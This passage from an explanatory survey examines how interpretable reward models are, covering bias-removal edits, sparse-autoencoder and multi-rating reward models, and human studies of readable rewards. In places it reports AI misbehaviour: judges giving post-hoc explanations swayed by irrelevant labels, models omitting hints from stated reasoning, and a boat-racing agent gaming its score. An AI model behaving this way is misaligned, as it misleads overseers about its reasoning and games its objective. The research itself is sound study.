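The patching figures also warrant caution. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31, while the scores of preferred and rejected helpfulness answers differed by only 6.4 on average. The swap probably put the network into a state that no real text would produce, rather than turning the preferred answer into the rejected one. Nadaf's library includes a check for such states, but this comparison used plain patching.

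The main weakness is that each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. Patching all the components takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for computing the contributions. Nadaf acknowledges that the individual figures are rough estimates but considers the conclusion solid, since none of the six cases showed good agreement. The conclusion seems fair as a warning against treating contributions as causes, but the value of −0.256 could change a great deal with more pairs.

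Nadaf also looked for directions in the network that represent whole concepts, by comparing its states on contrasting texts. In Skywork, all six directions pointed partly along w, including those for "confidence" and "hedging", which are supposed to be opposites. Adding more of a direction to the state raised the score in a straight line. The weighted sum produces a straight line for any direction added to the final state, though Nadaf reads the result as a strong sign that the network represents the concept as a direction. The slopes support the weighted sum as the explanation, because for all six concepts they are about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with w.

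When Nadaf tested actual answers, Skywork scored the more confident versions lower, although the "confidence" direction raises the score. That test used only two pairs of answers, so either result could be misleading, and at least one must be if both measure the same thing.

### Removing a bias from the score

If an unwanted preference lies along a single direction, a developer can remove it without retraining. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this on five reward models: four recent ones that did well on leaderboards and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

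To find the direction for length, they took long and short correct answers to the same questions, averaged the final state over each group and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling the result to length 1, they had a direction p. The edit removes the part of the state that lies along p:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

When the score is a weighted sum of this state, the edit amounts to changing the reward direction, since

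$$w \cdot h' + b = \left(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\right) \cdot h + b$$

In the invented example, w was (3, −1). If p is (0, 1), the direction for "repeats itself", the new weights are (3, 0), and repetition no longer affects the reward. But if the repetitive examples also happened to give more reasons, p might come out as (0.6, 0.8), and the new weights would be (2.4, −1.8). Because the examples didn't isolate repetition, the edit would make reasons count for less and increase the penalty for repetition it was meant to remove.

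To test for length bias, the researchers measured how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one on school mathematics problems. They then repeated the test with the correct answer padded to more than twice its original length. A model without length bias should do equally well on both tests.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, after edit |
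|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The old model simply gave long answers higher scores. Once the edit removed this bias, it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The four recent models have the opposite bias, probably because their developers overcorrected when trying to stop them from favouring length. The edit closed most of the gap for three of them and had little effect on the fourth. It barely changed accuracy on the short answers for any of the four.

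The edit also worked well for expressions of uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but" in front of a correct answer had lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and the edit almost eliminated this penalty. It also made the preference for direct answers more sensible. Before the edit, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct version of a correct answer in about 99% of cases on one knowledge test, whether or not it could identify the answer as correct. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version in 65% of cases when it could identify the answer as correct and 34% when it couldn't.

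All five reward models were more accurate when the right answer appeared at certain places in a list. The position edit significantly reduced this bias for three of the five in each of the two formats tested. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before editing and between 69.3% and 70.1% when the length, position and uncertainty edits were each applied separately.

To test for flattery, the researchers chose questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. With the suggestion added, the reward models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for "agrees with the user" couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. This is expected because a single subtraction lowers the score for agreement whether or not the user is right, and a good reward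 model has to treat those two cases differently.

Fein and colleagues also found that every reward model favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations were weak on average (about 0.1) but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. They expect this bias to be hard to remove with a linear edit too, because style is hard to separate from content and the effect of style depends on the prompt.

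Even a successful edit may not have the intended effect on training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against one of the Skywork reward models with a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. The researchers argue that biases are correlated, so when one no longer increases the reward, training may strengthen another, and that tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect this. They tested a simple penalty, not the edit described above, but the argument applies to both.

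### How far to trust the features

Fein and colleagues knew which biases they were looking for, but sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. In that case, it is especially important that the features the autoencoders find are real, and Barez and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that they are.

Some features are never active, and in a poorly tuned autoencoder these can make up 10% to 50% of the total. This mostly wastes capacity. Duplicate features are a bigger problem, because removing one leaves others that represent the same thing. Something similar happened in the 2024 experiments, where separate features responded to different parts of a web address and removing the top five still didn't cancel the penalty.

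Features also change with the size of the autoencoder. A single feature in a small autoencoder may split into several in a larger one, so that "bank" becomes "investment bank" and "river bank". In a reward model, this would divide one large effect on the score into several small ones that might not appear on a list of the most important features. A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" because that word has its own feature. A feature that appears to detect insults could likewise miss a particular insult, and an inspector who relied on it would not notice.

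The most serious problem is that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, although common and clear ones tend to reappear. A list like the 32 safety features in *SAFER* might therefore be quite different after another training run. There may be no single correct list, since several sets of features can reproduce the network's activity equally well.

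Barez and colleagues recommend checking each important feature by intervention. Removing it should remove the effect, activating it alone should produce the effect, and neither should change much else. They also suggest that someone looking for a particular concept may do better with a method that starts from labelled examples, like the one Fein and colleagues used for length.

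## Does splitting the score into named parts make a reward model transparent?

The reward models in the last two sections produce a single score, and researchers had to work out afterwards what affects it. Developers can instead build one that produces several named scores, such as "helpfulness" and "safety", and combines them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that this would make biases visible and fixable. Suppose 40% of an answer's high score came from its helpfulness and 60% from its length. A developer who could see this split could change the reward model to score helpfulness alone.

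### Nineteen ratings and a gate

The reward model ArmoRM is built on FsfairX, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers kept FsfairX's network fixed and added 19 outputs, each a weighted sum of the network's last internal state. They fitted these outputs to ratings from eight datasets, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Converting ratings into choices between two answers loses information. For example, a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 and a pair rated 2 and 3 both become "second answer preferred".

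A second, much smaller network, called the gate, reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score of answer y to prompt x is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\left[r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is a rating, $g_i$ is its weight, and the last term corrects for wordiness. An invented example, which leaves out that correction, has only two ratings, helpfulness and safety. For a question about fractions, the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1. For a question about household chemicals, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Each question gets two answers, and the ratings for one question's answers match those for the other's.

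| | Helpfulness | Safety | Total for fractions | Total for chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Answer Q | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

P wins under the first prompt and Q under the second. Fixed weights couldn't produce this reversal, which is why Wang and colleagues considered them too rigid.

Without the correction, any sum with positive weights would have favoured wordy answers, because most of the ratings rose with the rating for verbosity. The researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating had no rank correlation with verbosity on one large dataset, UltraFeedback. This removes the average trend in that dataset, but on other prompts the score may still favour wordy answers or penalise them for detail that the user needed.

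ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the RewardBench test, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Its largest gains over FsfairX were on hard chat questions (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), and it did slightly worse on easy chat. Splitting the score into named parts evidently didn't prevent good accuracy. But the researchers also trained the gate on ten sets of preference pairs and didn't compare ArmoRM with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs, so the improvement may come partly from the data.

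ArmoRM passes the calculation test only for its last step. Anyone with the 19 ratings and the weights can work out the total, but the ratings come from a network as large as an ordinary reward model, and the weights come from a gate with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Naming the outputs doesn't make the network's internal processing more consistent either. Nadaf found that the depth at which the preferred answer begins to score higher varies much more from pair to pair in ArmoRM than in Skywork. Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy; they neither asked people to predict scores nor trained a language model on the reward.

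### What the labels stand for

Named parts ought to do best on the meaning test, but "helpfulness" appears twice in ArmoRM. One rating comes from a dataset that 200 annotators in the United States labelled under written guidelines, and the other from a dataset that GPT-4 labelled under different guidelines. Wang and colleagues kept the two apart because the judges and the rules differed. That was sensible, but it means a reader can't tell from the word alone what either number measures.

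The weights can be stranger than the ratings. Wang and colleagues' online documentation for ArmoRM includes a demonstration with the prompt "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?" These are the three largest weights after the verbosity correction:

| Rating | Weight |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
| Following instructions | 0.079 |

The negative weight comes from the correction. The largest weight, on code complexity, is harder to explain because neither the prompt nor the answer contains any code. The gate learned only to predict which answer people prefer, so it could use any rating that helped, whatever its name. The researchers fitted the code-complexity output to ratings of code, and it is unclear what it measures when the answer is a list of adjectives. The label would therefore mislead a reader who trusted it. This is only one prompt, though,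 and the large weight may not matter much, because it affects the choice between two answers only if their ratings differ.

### Building the autoencoder into the reward model

ArmoRM needs ratings for every named part. SARM needs only ordinary preference pairs, because its parts are the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained it in two stages:

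1. They trained the autoencoder on the internal state halfway through a Llama 3 language model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the state at the last token of each sentence, in the hope of getting features for what a whole sentence says.
2. They discarded the upper half of the language model and attached the autoencoder's encoder in its place. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained the remaining layers, along with one weight per feature, on a set of about 80,000 preference pairs.

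The score is then

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of feature i at the last token of the answer and $w_i$ is its weight. For the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. When researchers add an autoencoder to a finished reward model, part of the score remains unexplained. SARM leaves no remainder, because it computes the score from the features alone.

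GPT-4o described the features after reading texts that activated them. Four of the published examples are below.

| GPT-4o's description | Weight | One of the texts that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The end of a worked chemistry problem |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
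| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

The signs make sense, but two of the descriptions fit their texts poorly. Inviting further questions is polite rather than ethical, and the advice about aliases is dubious but not insulting. If the second feature responds to the way assistants close a message, SARM rewards a stock phrase labeled as ethics. The first feature will often have no influence on which answer to a mathematics question wins, because both answers normally contain calculations and the feature adds about the same amount to each. Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper that training an autoencoder does not guarantee that its features match the concepts people want.

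The next table shows results on RewardBench 2, the successor to the test used for ArmoRM.

| Reward model | Score |
|---|---|
| SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 |
| Skywork, 7.5 billion parameters | 71.8 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on all tokens | 71.5 |
| SARM, random layer instead of the trained encoder | 68.4 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 |
| SARM, 2.7 billion parameters | 64.2 |
| SARM, 2.0 billion parameters | 62.5 |

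Zhang and colleagues conclude that building in the features does not reduce quality. The largest SARM beat Skywork, but much of its lead came from one of the six categories, "ties", which covers questions with several equally good answers. Across the other five, its average lead was 0.7 points. Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score by 5.2 points. The random version still beat ArmoRM, so SARM gets most of its accuracy without the features that make it readable.

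### Changing one weight

Because the score is a sum, a developer can in principle change a preference by changing one number. To test this, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. They then rescored RewardBench 2, comparing the preferred answers to safety prompts with all other answers. Scores for the preferred safety answers shifted clearly upward, while the distribution for the rest barely moved.

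Part of this result follows from the formula, since a larger weight changes the score wherever the feature is active and nowhere else. The experiment shows that the feature is active on many safe answers and on relatively few of the others. But the most important comparison is between the safe and rejected answers to safety prompts, and the second group mixes those rejected answers with all the answers on other subjects. If the rejected answers' scores had risen as much as those of the safe answers, the second group's distribution might hardly have changed, and SARM would be no better at choosing the safe answer. Zhang and colleagues show the shift in two plots but don't give the accuracy on safety pairs before and after the change.

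A reader could add up SARM's 192 products by hand. Most people would not do this for every answer, but it is far less work than stepping through a language model's computation. It is an open question whether the descriptions help anyone predict a score. This would be easy to test by showing people the active features of two answers and asking which answer scores higher.

### The same idea with a thousand examples

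In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use autoencoder features to save data and computation. They take a pretrained language model and a pretrained autoencoder, without changing either. They compare how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected answers, then keep the 128 that most favour preferred answers and the 128 that most favour rejected ones. For a new answer, they measure how far the language model's internal state points along each feature's direction, and a small neural network turns the resulting 256 numbers into a score.

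With 1,000 labelled examples per task, SparseRM reached 94.4% accuracy on safety comparisons, 90.2% on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and 93.6% on truthfulness. It has 0.13 million trainable parameters, while the reward models it was compared with have between 39 and 108 million.

| Input to the small network | Safety | Provocative prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 chosen directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
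| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature activity itself | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| The whole internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions come within three points of the chosen ones in accuracy, and the whole state is as accurate or slightly more so. The high accuracy is therefore little evidence that the directions correspond to anything a person would recognise. The chosen directions did seem to help a little in training. When the researchers used each reward model to filter examples for training a language model, SparseRM gave results 0.3 to 1.2 points better than the whole state did. They think this is because the directions are more stable when the language model's own answers differ from the training data.

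SparseRM is the least readable of these designs, although Liu and colleagues call it interpretable. In SARM, most features have zero activity, so a reader can ignore them. SparseRM's 256 measurements are almost never zero, so they all affect the score. A small network with 512 hidden units combines them, so the score is no longer a weighted sum. Even a reader who knew what every direction stood for couldn't tell from a list of weights whether a given direction raises or lowers the score. Liu and colleagues tried using feature activity, which is readable, as the input but rejected it because it was less accurate.

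### Reasons in words

Other reward models, called generative reward models, write an explanation in ordinary language and then a verdict. Developers often use a general language model, called a judge, in the same way. They may also supply a rubric, a list of criteria to score separately. For example, they might have the model score a summary on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then take a weighted sum of the four scores as the total. This resembles ArmoRM, but the criteria can be whole sentences, and developers can change them without new training.

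Although anyone can read a judge's explanation, it may not show how the judge reached its verdict, because the usual training doesn't reward accurate explanations. According to *R-Align* (2026), developers train and evaluate generative reward models on whether the final verdict matches the human choice and ignore the quality of the reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that sees only text can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. A person reading a judge's explanation can't distinguish them either, since they also see only text.

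*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from ArmoRM's) compared the reasons 19 language models gave with human experts' reasons. GPT-5 broke the experts' explanations for each pair of answers into three to seven separate points. Each model listed its five main reasons and chose an answer, and another language model counted how many of the experts' points appeared in the list.

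One prompt asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a length limit of 100. The experts preferred the second answer, noting that the first left out the product's name and went over the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose the second answer, but o3's reasons matched three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised the answer for its emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the advertisements were that short.

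Over the whole test, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the human experts' points. Even the best models recovered only about 40%. That figure slightly understates how well the models reasoned, because a list of five reasons can't cover seven points, and a model may have a good reason that the experts left out.

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons match human reasons less well. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching reasons, so that a correct verdict with irrelevant reasons earned nothing. The share of recovered points rose from 25% to 37%, and accuracy on two tests was 3 and 7 percentage points higher than with training on verdicts alone. Rewarding better reasons apparently produced a better judge. But this doesn't show that the reasons produce the verdict, because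 a judge could learn to list the points experts usually make and still choose the longer answer.

### Do the stated reasons move the score?

To find out, one has to change something and see whether the verdict and the explanation change together. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave judges pairs of summaries, one written by a language model and one assembled by an older program that extracts sentences. They kept the summaries the same and changed only the labels:

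- no label
- the true source of each summary
- the two sources swapped
- an official-looking badge that carries no information
- swapped labels, followed by the true ones

A judge that relies on the text should give the same verdict and much the same explanation when the labels are swapped. Tapwal and colleagues measured changes in the verdict. Where the verdict stayed the same, they also checked how much the explanation had changed and whether its wording had shifted towards the label. If a judge prefers a summary for its "careful selection of sentences" and, after the swap, prefers the same summary for its "natural flow", at least one explanation probably reflects the label more than the text. Some change in wording is expected even without a swap, since language models rarely write the same paragraph twice.

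They report that labels and badges substantially affected both verdicts and explanations. In another test, the researchers gave the judge two identical summaries and added signs of length or confidence to sway it. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted. This is the clearest case, because any explanation that cites a difference between the summaries themselves must be wrong. The results also agree with earlier work that Tapwal and colleagues review, in which language models followed a hint in the question and left it out of their stated reasoning.

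A rubric alone doesn't solve this, since a judge can decide first and then fill in the criteria to match. Tapwal and colleagues make this harder by having the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, that it cannot edit later. The judge then scores each criterion using only the notes, and the total decides the ranking. This made judges much less sensitive to labels than the other methods they tried. Because the score depends on the notes, a reader can also test the notes as an explanation by deleting one and seeing whether the score falls. However, a label can still influence which notes the judge writes.

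### Principles extracted from choices

Researchers can also look for written principles that would account for the human choices, instead of asking a judge for reasons. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues have a language model propose principles that might explain individual choices, such as "prefer the more concise answer". They group similar proposals, test each one on many pairs and keep those that predict the choices best. A language model then tries to reproduce the original choices using the short list.

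The share of human choices that a language model reproduces with the list of principles has to be compared with the share it reproduces without the list. If it agrees with people 70% of the time without the principles and 71% with them, the principles explain almost nothing. Findeis and colleagues therefore also used data in which they had reversed the human choices, so that the model's default preferences were no help. The principles improved agreement a great deal on the reversed choices, but much less on the original ones, which the model's default preferences already matched fairly well.

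*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in the difference between two answers, has a language model describe them, and measures how well they predict people's choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the predictive signal that black-box models could find. Predictive signal here means accuracy above chance, so if guessing gets 50% of choices right and a black-box model gets 70%, features that capture three quarters of the signal get 65%. The features also revealed that users of one popular comparison website tended to vote against refusals, even when the alternative was toxic.

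Both methods describe a dataset, and a reward model trained on that data may have learned something else. Their descriptions are meaningful, and they come closest to testing whether a reader can predict the score, although the reader is a language model or a regression and it predicts human choices rather than scores. A principle like "prefer the more concise answer" can't be calculated by hand, and it doesn't specify how to weigh conciseness against accuracy when the two conflict.

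### Can a name be checked?

The main objection to all these designs is that a label such as "helpfulness" names a score without defining it, and the total can be understood only as well as the scores that make it up. The objection applies in practice to ArmoRM, where two ratings share a name and a rating for code carries the most weight on a question about adjectives. A misleading label may be worse than none, because a developer who sees a high score for "honesty" may not investigate further.

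Defenders can reply that a named part can be useful without being fully defined, because people can check, reweight or dispute it without having to do the same for the whole score. ArmoRM's documentation gives a small example of checking, in which five predicted ratings for the list of synonyms are compared with the actual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.8 | 3 |
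| Correctness | 2.9 | 3 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1.4 | 2 |
| Verbosity | 1.3 | 2 |

A developer who repeated this for a few hundred answers would know which ratings to trust. An ordinary reward model's score of 4.8 can't be checked this way, because no annotator gave an answer that score. Someone who disagrees with a helpfulness rating can also read the annotators' guidelines and dispute them.

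Reweighting the parts is less reliable than checking them, because changing one part at a time works well only when the parts measure different things. Most of ArmoRM's ratings rose with verbosity before the correction, and ratings for helpfulness and correctness probably overlap too. If a developer halves the weight of one, the other may keep the score nearly the same.

The reply is strongest for ratings, because they can be compared with human judgements. It is weaker for SARM, where nobody has rated answers for "ethical considerations" and a language model generated the description from a few texts. A developer could collect such ratings for the most influential features, but would then have to pay for the annotation that SARM was designed to avoid. For a judge's explanation, the reply holds only if the score depends on the reasons given. Otherwise, a user could refute every reason without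 changing the score.

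## Do people understand a reward function they can read?

Some researchers have tested whether people understand a readable reward or value function, which most of the work described so far did not do. Their experiments cover explanations of a reward, forecasts split by type of reward, and rewards that participants wrote themselves.

### Weights or a summary

The obvious way to explain a readable reward is to show it to people, for example as a list of features and weights. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared this approach with a broad range of other explanations. The study varied the number of features in the reward and measured how well people understood it and how much mental effort that took.

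Direct information worked well for both simple and complex rewards. But understanding fell and workload rose as the number of features grew, and people who received all or nearly all of the reward reported higher workload. Abstractions, which summarise the reward, supported understanding better than anything except direct information. When the reward was complex, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

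Suppose a delivery robot's reward has twelve weighted terms, and a summary reads "avoids people first, then saves time". The summary is much easier to remember than twelve numbers, but someone who wants to know whether the robot would pass close to one person to save ten minutes needs the numbers. Sanneman and Tucker (2024) later generated abstractions automatically, using a method from information theory that balances an explanation's complexity against how informative it is. They also ran experiments to relate these two quantities to workload and understanding.

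### Reward bars in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people at Oregon State University. None had taken an AI course or majored in computer science, though 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The participants watched an agent play a simple game. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies were harmed.

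The agent used reward decomposition, so it forecast each of six types of reward separately, such as "enemy fort destroyed". The researchers showed these forecasts as bars for each possible action. They also made saliency maps, which marked the objects each forecast was most sensitive to. One group saw the bars, another saw the maps, another saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score.

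At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move and then saw the move with its explanation. They had to predict first because the agent always picks the action with the highest total, so the bars would have revealed the move. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of concepts.

People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group did. The bars seemed to matter more than the maps. The difference between everyone who had seen bars and everyone who had not was significant (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086).

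The bars also helped some people notice a flaw in the forecasts. The agent expected large losses from hitting its own allies, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned its forecasts while making random moves, some of which hit allies, and the forecasts still included those accidents after the random moves stopped. Only eight participants pointed this out, all of them from the group that saw the bars, and they were a small share of that group. None had training in AI, and a single total would have hidden the error.

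No explanation consistently improved people's predictions, however, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. At three of the decisions, people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control participant correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with more information tried to take all of it into account. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

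When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group predicted its choice better than chance. At one of these decisions, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong. The agent's own health determined that choice, and the maps showed how much the agent attended to its health, but the bars did not. A person can therefore describe an agent's goals well and still fail to predict what it will do.

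### Experts who wrote their own rewards

The strategy-game players were beginners, but in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied 30 people who had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a class that covered it in depth. Most were PhD students. The participants had an hour to write a reward for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and to choose a training algorithm and its settings.

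The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it must go back to the water to drink. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One participant submitted these:

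| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and the reward table ranks the states in that order. But the agent gets the most reward by staying at the water and drinking forever.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids used, and the agent happens to get there without becoming thirsty. On the way it earns 0.3 per step, the same as it would at the water. It can then eat for about ten steps on average before thirst stops it, which earns 10. It loses 9 on the nine steps back, when it is hungry and thirsty. Eating and returning therefore earn a total of 1 over 19 steps, while drinking for those steps would have earned 5.7.

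Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by computing the best policy for it and checking whether this policy did as well at the real task as the best policy for the real goal. Bad luck in training therefore couldn't cause a failure. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of participants had written a reward that passed, compared with only 47% when food and water were in opposite corners. Some rewards were right on one map and wrong on another, although the participants who wrote them knew that the positions would vary.

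The researchers took notes as participants thought aloud. Most participants (83%) chose the numbers by asking how good each state was, as the table's author did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Recognizing this didn't always help, since one participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted +0.5 for that state.

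The participants could also have avoided the problem by using a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. This reward describes the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added something to guide the agent. A $10 bonus for the agents with the highest cumulative performance may have encouraged this, because it gave participants a reason to want fast learning.

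Participants tried about four rewards each, and many settled on one that suited their own training setup. The researchers retrained agents on all of these rewards with three standard algorithms. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least on the easy maps. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. In one case, agents trained on the discarded reward spent about 28 steps per episode without hunger during training, compared with 0.2 for the submitted reward.

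These people had only an hour, and they were writing their own rewards rather than reading someone else's. A reviewer with no stake in the numbers might be more careful, but would still have to do the calculation above, and few readers would think of doing it because the four numbers look so sensible. Trained people got the behaviour wrong even though the reward passes the tests of calculation, meaning and score prediction.

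Experts seem to work in much the same way. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the reward in all eight publications whose authors described their process was a weighted sum, adjusted by hand until the trained policy was satisfactory. Outsiders would have had trouble checking the results, because only one of the ten papers examined fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

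### Telling a teacher what the robot doesn't know

An explanation can also help the people who supply the data for a learned reward, by showing them what the robot has failed to learn so they can concentrate on teaching it. Merker and colleagues tested this with twelve people who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug of coffee. The reward had four features: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, keep away from the laptop, and keep away from people. Participants knew all four, but the robot's existing demonstrations had neglected one.

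Each participant gave demonstrations under three conditions. The robot only asked for a demonstration, showed its current attempt first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers added the new demonstrations to the old ones, learned a reward from them, and measured how well its top-ranked trajectories did on the true reward. In the table, a value of 1 would equal the full range between the worst and best available trajectories.

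| What the robot did before the demonstration | Change in result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current attempt | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, although the difference was only about 4% of the range. Watching the robot's attempt was hardly better than nothing, and participants who watched it often misjudged which feature was the problem.

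However, most of the gain depended on how the algorithm used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, it assumed that the person had concentrated on that feature, so it gave the demonstration more weight for that feature and less for the others. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations gave −0.017, no better than those from the other conditions. With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation did change what people demonstrated, but its main benefit may have been that the algorithm could weight each demonstration toward the feature the person was trying to show.

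The wording could also be misunderstood. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept as far away as they could. Naming a feature doesn't tell the teacher what the robot has learned about it so far. Participants didn't clearly prefer the explanations, either. Five preferred them, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred neither. Workload did not differ significantly.

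### Explaining a question

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) then replaced the demonstrations with comparisons. Twelve participants watched pairs of simulated trajectories for the same coffee task and chose the better one in each pair, making ten choices for each neglected feature. The researchers varied whether the robot relied on what it had learned from the old demonstrations or discarded its beliefs about the neglected feature, and whether it named that feature before asking or gave no explanation.

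Both changes significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, made their purpose clearer to participants and reduced workload. The explanations didn't significantly affect whether participants felt able to express what the robot needed to learn, or which condition they preferred.

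As with the demonstrations, the method assumes that people who receive an explanation consider only the named feature when they choose. The better rewards may therefore come partly from a more accurate model of the person and not only from better answers. The assumption also caused a problem in simulations with one neglected feature. Explained questions helped quickly, but the learned reward then got worse as more answers came in. Answers about the laptop alone don't show how much the laptop matters compared with keeping the mug upright. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

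### Four numbers and 65,536 features

No explanation was best for every task. People could learn what a reward contains by reading the reward itself, though a summary took less effort when the reward was complex. Reward bars together with saliency maps helped beginners describe an agent, but nothing reliably helped them predict its next move. Telling people the name of a feature helped them teach a robot more than showing them its behaviour did, as long as the robot took into account what it had told them. About half of the experts wrote a reward that failed on some maps, even though they could see all four numbers in it.

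The rewards were small by the standards of language models. The strategy game had six types of reward, the grid had four numbers and the coffee task had four features, while ArmoRM has 19 ratings and the larger SARM has 65,536 features. If adding features to small rewards already increases people's workload and reduces their understanding, people will probably need summaries of a language reward model, and someone will have to decide what those summaries leave out.

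The terms were also much clearer than the labels of SARM's features, which don't always fit the texts that activate them. "Distance to the laptop" means nearly the same to everyone, even if people disagree about the right distance. In the strategy game, the bars showed the agent's actual forecasts, and in both robot studies with human participants, the robot always named the right feature. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether people would notice a wrong label.

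## Does knowing the reward tell you how the trained system will behave?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. Researchers at OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-driven race, so they included the game in an internal set of tests. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

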